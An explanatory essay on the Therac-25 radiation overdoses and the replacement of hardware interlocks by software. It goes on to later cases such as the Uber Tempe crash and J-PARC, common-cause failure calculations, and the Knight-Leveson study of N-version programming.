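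In Tyler, the screen showed the mode the operator had entered, a "verified" message from the program, and a dose reading from sensors that the beam had overwhelmed. The readings were consistent with one another, but they all came from the system that had failed, so the display couldn't reveal the failure. Leveson and Turner conclude that the patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the problem was.

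### Why operators pressed "proceed"

Some of the machine's error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which identified a channel in the electronics. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. A sheet on the side of the Tyler machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. Leveson says AECL had expected to use the messages only during its own development.

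The operator could press "P" to proceed after a pause, up to five times before the program suspended the treatment. According to *System Safety*, a Computing Cases teaching case on the accidents, AECL added this option because the beam was regularly slightly "out of tune" and the software kept interrupting treatments.

Interruptions were routine. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to doses that were too low. Rose cites a much lower figure for Marietta of up to four error messages a day. Neither account relies on a log, so the true rate is uncertain and may have varied between clinics. The operator in Tyler testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, which is common when almost every alarm is harmless.

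The operator's decision to press "P" was reasonable given what she knew. The centre had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years without a serious accident. The program had paused the treatment, as it did for minor problems, and the console showed that the patient had received 3% of his dose. She had learned in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. Stopping also carried a risk, because too little radiation may leave a tumour alive. Therac-25 users later discussed other problems that had caused underdoses of 10 to 30%.

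Pressing the "P" key did more harm in some accidents than in others. Leveson and Turner call the interface "a side issue", and the second Tyler accident supports that view. The operator ran into the room after the first shutdown, so the patient apparently received only one burst, yet it killed him. In Hamilton, however, stopping after the first of the five attempts would have spared the patient about four-fifths of the radiation, if each delivered the same dose. In Yakima in 1987, stopping after the first attempt would have spared the patient about half.

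### What AECL told the hospitals

AECL was the only party in contact with every clinic, so it had the best chance of noticing a pattern. AECL assured Still that the machine could not fire an unspread electron beam. He then told colleagues and a professional organisation about the Marietta injury. He later told Rose that AECL had then phoned him to warn that such talk was libellous unless he had proof.

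On 1 August 1985, after the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to four American users. It advised them to check by eye that the ion chamber was in position before each treatment, and to stop if an "H-tilt" message appeared with an incorrect dose. The letter did not mention that a patient had been hurt. Hager says that in March 1986, after the first Tyler accident, he asked AECL's staff about other overdoses and they said they knew of none. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident and received a report from Yakima, and the Marietta patient had filed her lawsuit.

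US law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA. Leveson and Turner cite a study by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, that found the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990.

### The 1983 fault tree

AECL's confidence rested partly on a fault tree safety analysis from March 1983. A fault tree starts with a hazard, such as an overdose, and works back through its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough, they meet at an OR gate, and their probabilities roughly add. If several causes must occur together, they meet at an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

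The analysis made three assumptions about the computer:

1. Extensive testing had reduced the number of programming errors, and the analysis left out any that remained.
2. Software does not wear out.
3. When a computer makes an error, the cause is a faulty component or random interference such as electromagnetic noise.

The second assumption is true, but it doesn't justify leaving software out. Parts wear out at random times, whereas a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. The third assumption excludes such mistakes by definition.

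AECL's fault tree did include a box for "computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion), and one for "computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL justified neither figure in its report, and apparently both covered only hardware failures. Leveson and Turner don't say whether the probabilities were per treatment or per hour. If they were per treatment, AECL expected the computer to select the wrong mode once in 250 million treatments. In Tyler, the program set the beam for the wrong mode twice in three weeks.

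Leaving a cause out of an OR gate in a fault tree gives it a probability of zero, so the calculated total can be tiny even when the missing cause is likely. Here the missing cause was the program, on which safety depended almost entirely.

AECL had little basis for assuming that testing had dealt with the errors. It had tested the program mostly as part of the complete machine, and only a "small amount" on a simulator. At a users' meeting, its quality assurance manager said AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Ordinary use repeats the same few sequences and may never include a correction made within eight seconds. Leveson says AECL confused reliability with safety. The program was reliable, since it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, but its reliability did not limit the harm it could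 do when it failed.

AECL carried out a second safety analysis after the accidents, this time including software, and issued the final report in November 1988. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, another sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, says that AECL assumed a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every software event, based on the program's history. If the 1983 figures were also per hour, the estimate for selecting the wrong energy had risen ten-million-fold. The sidebar criticises using one rate for every kind of error, comparing it to giving every type of car failure the same rate. It approves of AECL's assumption that when software caused a problem, other parts of the software would not catch it.

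### A microswitch and "five orders of magnitude"

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the microswitch failure they suspected in Hamilton, so they wired in the error they had assumed and studied its effects. They found real weaknesses, including that a single broken switch line could make the position code ambiguous and that the plunger that locked the turntable could extend when the turntable was far from any correct position.

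AECL made the position sensing tolerate the failure of any one switch and added a software check for whether the turntable was moving. In September 1985 it told hospitals that its analysis showed the "hazard rate" had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet in its final report on the accident to the FDA, the company wrote that it could not be firm about the exact cause.

Leveson and Turner suggest where the number may have come from. A microswitch has a typical failure probability of about 10⁻⁵. If an error now required two switches to fail, and the switches failed independently, the probability would fall to 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100,000 times lower. But such a figure describes only errors caused by switches. The effect on patients depends on the share of the total risk that came from switches:

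```
risk before the change = switch faults + all other causes
risk after the change  = switch faults / 100,000 + all other causes
```

If switch faults had caused half of the risk, the change would have roughly halved it. Even eliminating switch faults would have made the machine 100,000 times safer only if all other causes, including the program, had accounted for no more than a hundred-thousandth of the original risk, and AECL had no evidence that they did.

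The figure soon affected a patient's care at Yakima, where the machine had received the modifications in early September 1985. In December, a woman there developed striped redness on her hip after a treatment. The staff ruled out her chemotherapy because it should have affected other treated areas as well. When they learned that she slept on a heating pad, they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose because of the new safety devices and the promised improvement, which he converted to 10,000,000 percent. Judd told Rose, "Based on that letter we figured it couldn't be the machine."

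The hospital nevertheless wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. AECL did not investigate. On 24 February it replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, and gave two pages of technical reasons. According to Leveson, AECL's evidence included the same risk figure. AECL added that apparently no other patients had had similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown and kept using the machine. The first Tyler overdose happened less than four weeks after AECL's reply.

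The reasoning had become circular. AECL's figure led the hospital to doubt that the machine was at fault, and AECL used the apparent lack of other injuries as evidence that the machine was safe. An injury that a hospital attributed to another cause could not count against the figure.

### Requests for an independent turntable sensor

An independent consultant drew a different conclusion from the Hamilton accident. Hired by the clinic's parent organisation, the Ontario Cancer Foundation, he reported in September 1985 that the machine needed a way to verify the turntable's position without the computer. He suggested a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose output changes continuously as the turntable rotates. Unlike three on-off switches, it can measure positions between the three correct ones.

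In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install a potentiometer as an independent interlock on the turntable's position. It also asked that dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment, so that operators could no longer resume by pressing "P". In January 1986, the Hamilton clinic's lawyer also requested the potentiometer and reported four further incidents with the turntable.

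AECL did not install an independent interlock at that time. It kept the pauses but let an operator proceed only three times instead of five. By the earlier estimate for Hamilton, three attempts would still have delivered about 8,000 to 10,000 rads. Gordon Symonds, who had analysed the machine for the Canadian regulator, said that AECL would eventually have had to comply with the letter, but the Tyler accidents changed everyone's priorities.

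AECL announced the potentiometer and a hardware turntable interlock on 3 February 1987, 17 months after the consultant's report. Four of the six overdoses happened during those months, but a turntable interlock could have prevented at most the two in Yakima.

Some hospitals added their own safety checks without waiting for AECL. A clinic in Vancouver added an interlock that checked the current from the electron gun. AECL called it redundant, but the other users disagreed. Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto fitted its own monitor to measure each pulse before it treated any patients with its Therac-25.

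### The repairs

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents in a letter dated 15 April 1986, telling users to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the contacts open. The FDA objected that AECL had given no reason for this and had not described the danger. It declared the machine defective and required a corrective action plan, which AECL submitted in June 1986 with six changes. After the 1987 Yakima accident, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatments with the Therac-25. This advice remained in effect until August.

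AECL issued the fifth and final revision of the plan on 21 July 1987. Its main changes were as follows:

| Kind | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Single-pulse shutdown circuit | Stop the beam after one pulse above a fixed limit, independently of the software |
| Hardware | Potentiometer on the turntable | Show operators its exact position |
| Hardware | Interlock with the bending magnet | Allow X-ray mode only with the target and flattener in place |
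| Hardware | Turntable position interlock | Block the beam in the field-light position and between positions |
| Hardware | Foot switch | Allow certain parts to move only while the operator holds it down |
| Software | Corrections to the known faults | Prevent a repeat of the Tyler and Yakima errors |
| Software | Single-pulse shutdown | Provide a second way to stop a strong beam |
| Software | Suspension after every dose-related interruption | Make the operator re-enter all settings |
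| Software | Clear error messages and fewer active keys | Reduce mistakes at the console |
| Software | 23 other changes | Improve operation and reliability |

The hardware changes covered different failures. The single-pulse circuit could stop a beam like the one in Tyler, whatever its cause. But it relied on a signal from the ion chambers, and no chamber was in the beam when the turntable was in the field-light position. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but Leveson and Turner do not explain how. The users had asked for a fixed ion chamber, which would not depend on the turntable. AECL left it out of the plan and made it an option for individual clinics.

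AECL had proposed to keep the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions. The FDA refused because it regarded the dose measurements as safety interlocks. In HSE's terms, the FDA treated such a stop as a trip, which someone should investigate before the machine runs again.

The FDA's director of radiological products explained in February 1987 why software corrections alone were not enough. He wrote that the agency could not find every way the program might fail. Even if AECL had fixed the counter, he was not convinced that the program had no other dangerous errors. The FDA already knew of two more problems. If an operator gave the "beam on" command and then tried to edit the prescription, some editing keys could start the beam. If the operator entered a very low dose, the program could replace it with a stored value without notifying the operator.

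Ed Miller, also of the FDA, gave a more general reason. Both known faults occurred only if the operator acted within a very short period, and testing was unlikely to find every such error. Factories and hospitals had run these machines for thousands of hours without an accident. Designers therefore had to prevent disaster even when an unknown error occurred.

Hardware needs checking too. When the FDA reviewed AECL's description of the turntable interlock circuit, it found high signals where there should have been low ones, and vice versa. It also questioned the reliability of the potentiometer's design. But Leveson and Turner argue that hardware usually fails in fewer ways than a program, and that its failures are therefore easier to guard against.

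The 1988 safety analysis led to ten further hardware changes. An outside consultant had inspected the code for the most dangerous functions and found no path that would make them behave wrongly. But the code that controlled scanning and energy selection was too complex for the inspection to give high confidence in it. AECL decided to add interlocks independent of the computer for both functions and planned to finish all the hardware changes by mid-1989.

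The official record in GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* (1989) is much shorter. It lists the recall of five American machines and attributes it to two software defects. This is accurate for the faults AECL identified, but a designer who read only that entry might conclude that correcting the program was enough.

### How a working interlock hides a fault

An effective hardware interlock can hide a software fault for years, as the Therac-20's did. The same could happen on the repaired Therac-25. If the program set the beam wrongly, the new circuit would stop the beam after one pulse, and the staff might see only another interruption.

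AECL's plan partly addressed this. Only administrative staff could reset the new circuit, so the operator could not press a key and continue, and somebody else would hear of each trip. That person would still have had little to investigate, because the machine kept no log and AECL refused the hospitals' March 1987 request for access to the program's source code.

Without a log, a software error can always be mistaken for a brief hardware failure. If the turntable is in the wrong place, a switch may have sent a false signal, the program may have given a wrong command, or the motor may have failed to respond to a correct one. Afterwards, all the parts may work normally, as they did in Hamilton. In Chicago, Borger would probably have found the cause sooner with a record of the keystrokes before each blown fuse.

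Recording trips helps only if someone has time to investigate them. No clinic could have investigated 40 interruptions a day, and the Therac-25 responded to a slightly weak beam and a massive overdose with the same pause. Making every dose-related interruption trigger a suspension instead of a pause separated these faults from minor ones, but it would also have made a badly tuned beam much more disruptive. AECL and the hospitals also had to fix the ordinary faults that had made pauses routine, so that dose-related trips would be rare enough to investigate.

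## Why do designers replace hardware interlocks, and where else has it done harm?

Designers have good reasons for moving interlocks into software, and the Therac-25's constant interruptions illustrate one of them. A machine that stops 40 times a day for harmless reasons is hard to use, and a program can often distinguish harmless disturbances from dangerous ones. Few of these reasons require removing the hardware, but designers and operators have removed it in other fields too, sometimes with fatal results.

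### The case for software

The simplest reason is cost. A hardwired interlock needs its own sensor, wiring and relay, and someone has to install and test a new set on every machine. A software check takes a few lines of code, can use sensors the machine already has, and costs almost nothing to copy. It also takes up no room, which matters in a crowded bench instrument.

Software can reduce false trips. A simple relay acts as soon as a reading crosses its limit, whereas a program can wait for a second reading or compare two sensors. A false trip can ruin a week-long experiment, and in a self-driving car it can mean needless braking, which can be dangerous. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while the computer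 was driving between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The report doesn't attribute these crashes to needless braking, but they show why a designer would want to avoid it.

Software limits can also change with the experiment. A fixed limit has to allow for the most demanding work the machine will do, so it is too loose for everything else. At J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator laboratory, one magnet's power supply could be set as high as 340 amperes, although 120 was enough for routine experiments, according to Koseki and Hasegawa's *Present Status of J-PARC*. On a heating plate, a program could choose a suitable limit for each solvent on a list, whereas a limit set by a screw stays at 370 °C until somebody turns the screw.

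Software can detect conditions that are too complex for a switch or relay, such as the presence of a pedestrian, or a reaction giving off more heat than the amount of reagent should produce. It also makes faults easier to diagnose than a blown fuse does, because it can record which condition failed and what every other sensor was reading at the time.

Finally, people disconnect hardware interlocks that get in their way. In September 2025, South Korea's nuclear regulator, the NSSC, received a report that an institute had produced radiation after someone disconnected the interlock on its access door. A software check may protect staff better than a hardware interlock if they would leave the software on but disconnect the hardware.

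These are strong reasons to add software, but only cost, space and false trips are reasons to remove hardware. A laboratory that wants adjustable limits, complex checks or a log can add them in software and keep a hardwired interlock as an outer limit. If it sets that limit well beyond normal operation, false trips should be rare.

### What weighed with AECL

Leveson and Turner had little information about how AECL managed its software development, so they had to infer much of the company's reasoning. They give two general reasons for replacing hardware interlocks, cost and trust in software, and the evidence from AECL fits trust in software better.

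The Therac-25 was more compact than the Therac-20 because its accelerator folded the path along which the electrons gained speed. It was also cheaper to produce because it used a magnetron rather than a klystron as its energy source. Leaving out some switches and relays probably saved little by comparison. AECL and CGR cited competitive pressures when they ended their partnership in 1981. Those pressures may have made small savings more attractive, but there is no direct evidence of this.

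A wish to avoid false trips doesn't seem to have influenced AECL's decision to use software instead of hardware interlocks in the Therac-25, and the finished machine had many false trips. Diagnostics can't have been a high priority either, since many of the error messages were unexplained numbers. Fitting the hardware was also practical, because AECL added a turntable interlock and an independent shutdown circuit after the accidents.

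The best evidence of AECL's thinking is its 1983 fault tree, which left out programming errors. If the program could fail only when a component failed, a separate check on the turntable would have seemed to add little. But AECL did this analysis after designing the machine, so it may have been justifying a decision it had already made.

### Leveson's review thirty years later

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reviewed what had changed since the accidents and found that software still often replaces standard hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons. Where engineers keep the hardware, they often control it with software, so it is no longer independent.

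One of the two main reasons she gives is a widespread belief that software doesn't fail. Engineers would not knowingly let the failure of a single part cause a catastrophe, yet they trust software enough to remove the hardware that protected against its errors.

The other reason is that people confuse reliability with safety. Electromechanical systems that rarely broke down were usually safe, because engineers could test them almost exhaustively and correct design errors before use, so most of the remaining failures came from wear. This doesn't hold for software, because the same error can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another, as the Therac-20 and Therac-25 showed.

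Leveson adds that nearly all accidents involving software result from flawed requirements, where the program did what its designers specified but they had overlooked a danger. The coding errors in the Therac-25 were unusual. Checking a program against its specification can't reveal a danger that the specification omits, but an independent limit on temperature or dose can still protect against it.

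She also blames risk calculations. In every software accident she investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used such a calculation to argue that the accident could not happen. As an alternative, she cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes predicted probabilities. The navy lost one submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none of the submarines in the programme. But the programme involved much more than excluding probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that.

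Leveson gives no figures for how often designers replace interlocks, and her long experience comes largely from systems that failed. An accident fits the Therac-25 pattern only if someone had removed a separate safety function, switched it off or made it depend on the controller. Leveson mentions later radiotherapy overdoses, including some in which operators could not see or respond to error messages. She doesn't say that anyone had removed an interlock from those machines, so these overdoses don't show that the pattern recurred.

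### Uber's test car, 2018

The clearest later case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving computer. Volvo had already equipped it with City Safety, which warns the driver of an imminent collision and then brakes. City Safety worked when a person was driving, but switched off automatically whenever Uber's computer took over.

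Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The brakes also had no mechanism for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. These were real technical problems, and they show that an independent layer can interfere with the control system it is meant to guard.

Uber's own emergency braking was weaker. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It could then brake at up to 0.71 g, although the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. If braking at 0.71 g could no longer prevent the crash, the system only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, and Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene.

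The table compares what Uber's system did with what City Safety would have done in a simulation by Volvo.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | City Safety, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly and discards her earlier positions each time | |
| 2.5 | | Warns the driver |
| 1.4 | | Starts emergency braking |
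| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and waits one second | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h, compared with about 63 km/h in the actual crash.

Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 70 km/h, and City Safety was meant to protect pedestrians only up to 69 km/h. But the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, which used the same model of car and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed, so City Safety would probably have saved the woman's life.

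NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, not the disabled brakes. She kept looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to guard against inattention among the contributing factors. It found separately that switching off City Safety without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, so nobody else was watching the road.

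Better driving software could arguably have prevented the crash, but Uber corrected its software only afterwards, whereas City Safety was already in the car and did not depend on those corrections. Uber's computer recorded no malfunction during the trip, but Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which is the kind of flawed requirement Leveson describes. In Uber's simulation, a version of the software from September 2018 recognised the woman and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

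Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with City Safety left on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority. The problems that led Uber to switch off the protection were real, but the companies solved both within nine months.

City Safety is itself controlled by software, so this case supports making safety systems independent rather than making them hardware. Engineers disagree about how far a programmable device can replace a hardwired one.

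### Overridden and disconnected interlocks

On 19 August 2004, workers at Sterigenics, a sterilisation company in Ontario, California, were trying to fix a problem with a chamber that used ethylene oxide, a flammable gas. They bypassed safety interlocks while removing the gas, and a flammable mixture reached an open flame in a pollution-control device. The explosion slightly injured four employees and left the plant unusable, according to *Sterigenics Ethylene Oxide Explosion*, a page by the CSB, the US investigator of chemical accidents.

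According to the trade magazine EHS Today, investigators found that a maintenance supervisor had the authority to override the safety programs. The company had not made sure that the supervisor understood the danger. The Therac-25's software malfunctioned, but nothing in this account suggests that happened here. The weakness was that people could switch off the protection to finish a job.

The CSB recommended safeguards for similar plants, including real-time gas concentration monitoring connected to alarms and interlocks. A sensor that automatically blocked the gas from reaching the flame would probably have prevented the explosion, provided the supervisor's override did not also disable it. This is inferred from how the accident happened, so it is weaker evidence than the track test of the Volvo.

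A pesticide plant in West Virginia had an explosion after starting up with unchecked computer controls and bypassed safety interlocks. A CSB statement quoted in ISHN, another trade magazine, called starting up this way "unacceptable". The case fits the pattern, but the statement alone doesn't show that the interlocks would have prevented the explosion.

Some closer parallels involve laboratory instruments. On 27 May 2024, an X-ray fluorescence analyser, which identifies the elements in a sample, injured two workers who were servicing it at a Samsung plant in Giheung, South Korea. SamMobile, a technology news site, gives their doses as 94 and 28 sieverts, compared with a limit of 0.5. Either dose would be far above the lethal level if the whole body received it, but both workers survived to receive hospital treatment and their fingers had swollen, so the figures almost certainly describe doses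 to their hands.

The analyser had an interlock that should have prevented the injuries, but it did not work. According to Asia Business Daily's *NSSC Issues Corrective Measures and Fines to Samsung Electronics*, the regulator could not confirm the circumstances of an unauthorised manipulation and considered asking prosecutors to investigate it. If somebody disabled the interlock, the case partly fits the pattern, although software had not replaced the interlock.

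In September 2006, a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory noticed that one indicator on an X-ray diffractometer showed its shutter open after the instrument had received a command to close it. Other indicators wrongly showed it closed. The researcher worried that the shutter had also been open while he was loading the sample (ORNL, 2007). The reported problem was with the shutter and its indicators, so this isn't a case of a replaced interlock, but it shows why an interlock should sense the shutter's actual position rather than rely on the command to close it.

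### J-PARC: a trip that staff reset

The radioactive leak at J-PARC on 23 May 2013 is a useful contrast, because the equipment stopped and staff restarted it. The accident began when a failing circuit board kept a magnet's power supply from receiving its settings for 0.3 seconds. When the signal returned, the current jumped to 159 amperes. About 20 trillion protons then hit a gold target in 5 milliseconds, instead of the usual 30 trillion or so over two seconds.

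The pulse melted part of the gold and released radioactive material. Neither the target's container nor the room around the beam was airtight, so the material leaked into the experimental hall. Ventilation fans then blew some of it outside. Koseki and Hasegawa report that 34 workers received between 0.1 and 1.7 millisieverts, all below the legal limit.

An alarm had stopped the experiment at 11:55 a.m. According to The Japan Times' *J-PARC leak signals poor sense of crisis* (2013), the researcher in charge decided there was no danger and restarted the equipment 13 minutes later. Physics Today's *Japanese physics lab ignores radiation leak* (2013) summarises a Japanese newspaper report that the experiment stopped several more times as radiation levels rose and staff carried on each time. They turned on a ventilator at 3:15 p.m. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's editorial *Explosion at experiment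 facility "Unforeseen" again?* criticised the staff for resetting the safety device and continuing.

The first release came from a single pulse, not from resetting the alarm. *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC* (Koseki and Naito, 2014) lists the changes the laboratory made to the interlock. Before the accident, an abnormal current in the magnet triggered only a warning. Stopping the beam instead would not have been enough, because a shutdown took more than 6 milliseconds and the pulse lasted 5. The laboratory therefore made an abnormal current stop the beam and cut the response time to less than 1 millisecond. It also lowered the current limit from 340 to 120 amperes, well below the 159 reached in the accident.

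An airtight container might have kept the material in, however fast the pulse was. J-PARC later built one, improved the seals around the beam, and added filters to the hall's exhaust. These barriers work without first having to detect a fault.

A faster interlock would have stopped the beam sooner, but it might not have prevented the restart, because staff could still have reset it without understanding why it had tripped. *Recovery from the great earthquake in 2011 and a radioactive material leak* (Bessho, 2022) describes a new "alert status" for abnormal events that fall between a minor fault with a known cause and a serious accident. The facility manager brings together the people responsible, and they analyse the situation before trying to recover. The hall did not reopen to users until April 2015.

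### Why these cases give no accident rate

No published accident report describes an injury in a self-driving laboratory that fits this pattern. This is only weak evidence that such laboratories are safe, because they are new and there are still few of them. The hazards in the accidents above were also very different from those of most laboratory robots.

These cases also do not show how often replacing or disabling an interlock leads to harm. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many machines run without independent interlocks, for how long, and how many accidents they have, along with the same figures for similar machines that kept their interlocks. Investigators write reports about accidents, while machines that run for years on software interlocks without hurting anyone attract little attention.

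Disconnected interlocks can also go unnoticed when nobody gets hurt. The regulator, NSSC, paid an informant 5.12 million won for the report about the institute's door, and might never have known about it otherwise. Cases where protection worked are just as hard to count, because a software check that stops a dangerous command may leave only a line in a log, and a hardwired interlock may leave no record.

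## How much protection does independence add, and can a programmable device supply it?

The accident record contains no failure rates, but a short calculation shows how much protection a safety layer can add. That protection often depends less on the quality of the layer than on the share of control failures that also disable it. Engineers agree that this share should be small, but disagree about whether a programmable device can keep it small or whether people's safety should depend only on relays, locks and fixed circuits.

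### The accident rate

Suppose a control system fails dangerously L times a year. A share b of these failures also disables the safety layer, so nothing prevents an accident. In the remaining cases, a share of 1 − b, the safety layer works unless it has a fault of its own. The chance of that is p, its probability of failure on demand. Adding the two kinds of accident gives:

```
accidents per year = L × ((1 − b) × p + b)
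```

Suppose the control system fails dangerously once every two years (L = 0.5 a year), and the safety layer has a 1% chance of failing independently when it is needed (p = 0.01). With no safety layer, there would be an accident every two years. With a fully independent one, no control failure also disables the safety layer (b = 0), so the rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one accident in 200 years. If 10% of control failures also disable it (b = 0.1), the rate is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) = 0.0545 a year, or one accident in about 18 years. These numbers are illustrative.

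The table gives the average number of years between accidents for other values of p and b, with L still at 0.5.

| How often the safety layer fails on demand (p) | b = 0 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 18 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 100 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 180 | 20 |
| Never | No accidents | 200 | 20 |

The accident rate cannot fall below L × b, however small p becomes. With b = 0.1, a safety layer with p = 0 still allows an accident every 20 years, the same as a fully independent layer that fails one time in ten. A laboratory in this position would gain almost nothing from a more reliable safety relay and much more from removing whatever the relay shares with the controller.

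Leveson objects to calculations of this kind. She argues that nobody can assign a probability to a specific software flaw causing a serious loss, and that anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, similarly argues that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. It adds that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such high reliability. This is partly because testing would take too long. Aviation regulators want critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

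A laboratory's safety layer usually has an easier target. If it works on 300 randomly chosen demands in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 0.01. But the test demands have to resemble the real ones, and AECL's 2,700 hours of use didn't expose the fault triggered by a quick correction at the keyboard. Testers also learn little about b this way, because they normally trigger the safety layer while the controller is working. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest for b, the number that matters most. The formula is still useful for comparing designs, since the limit of L × b holds whatever the true values are.

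### How one fault can disable both

Control and protection can share much more than a computer. The table lists common examples.

| What they share | A fault that disables both |
|---|---|
| Sensor | A probe slips out of the flask, so the control loop and the limit check both read room temperature |
| Power supply | A voltage surge destroys the controller and the electronics of the safety layer |
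| Computer | The computer freezes while the heater is on, and the limit check freezes with it |
| Network | A failed network switch blocks the command to turn the heater down and the command to stop it |
| Software library | A library converts a sensor's signal to the wrong temperature in both programs |
| Programmer | One person misreads a data sheet and makes the same mistake in both programs |
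| Requirement | The specification gives the wrong temperature limit, and both programs follow it |

A wiring diagram can show a shared sensor, power supply, computer or network, but not a shared library, programmer or requirement. A mistake in a shared library or requirement, or by a shared programmer, can cause what Rausand calls a systematic failure in his university lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*. Replacing a worn part doesn't fix this kind of failure; someone has to change the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation.

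Rausand counts a protection as independent only if its designer can show that it has no potential common-cause failure with any other protection the design relies on. Few laboratories could fully meet this standard, since a flood or fire in the room could disable nearly everything on one bench. A realistic aim is to make b small, starting with the faults most likely to occur during an experiment.

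Adding copies of the same protection reduces p but may leave b unchanged. For example, an aircraft crashed in the 1980s because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Within a safety layer, safety engineers measure this problem with β, the share of failures that affect duplicated channels together. A draft of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) has an annex for estimating β from tables, so the value is partly a judgement about the design.

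### Do separately written programs fail independently?

A laboratory could have different people write the control program and the safety program. N-version programming extends this idea by having several people or teams each write a version of the program from the same specification, with the machine following the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

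Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

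Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reviews the experiment.

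The published counts also give a rough estimate of b for a second program that does the same job as the first. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, 26 times the average failure rate. A second program would therefore have given the right answer in about 98% of the cases where the first failed, which is a lot of protection but less than the 99.93% that independence would have given.

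About half of the 45 faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0°, and forgot that 180° also counts. The researchers believed that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. In their preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so keeping the programmers apart had not prevented them.

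Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the programs were small classroom exercises, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

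Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. In their experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs caused failures on the same inputs. They also cite a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. This is one side's account of a bitter argument, but the NASA study is a fairly direct answer to the main criticism, because its programmers used a method close to the one the critics preferred and one of the critics took part in the analysis.

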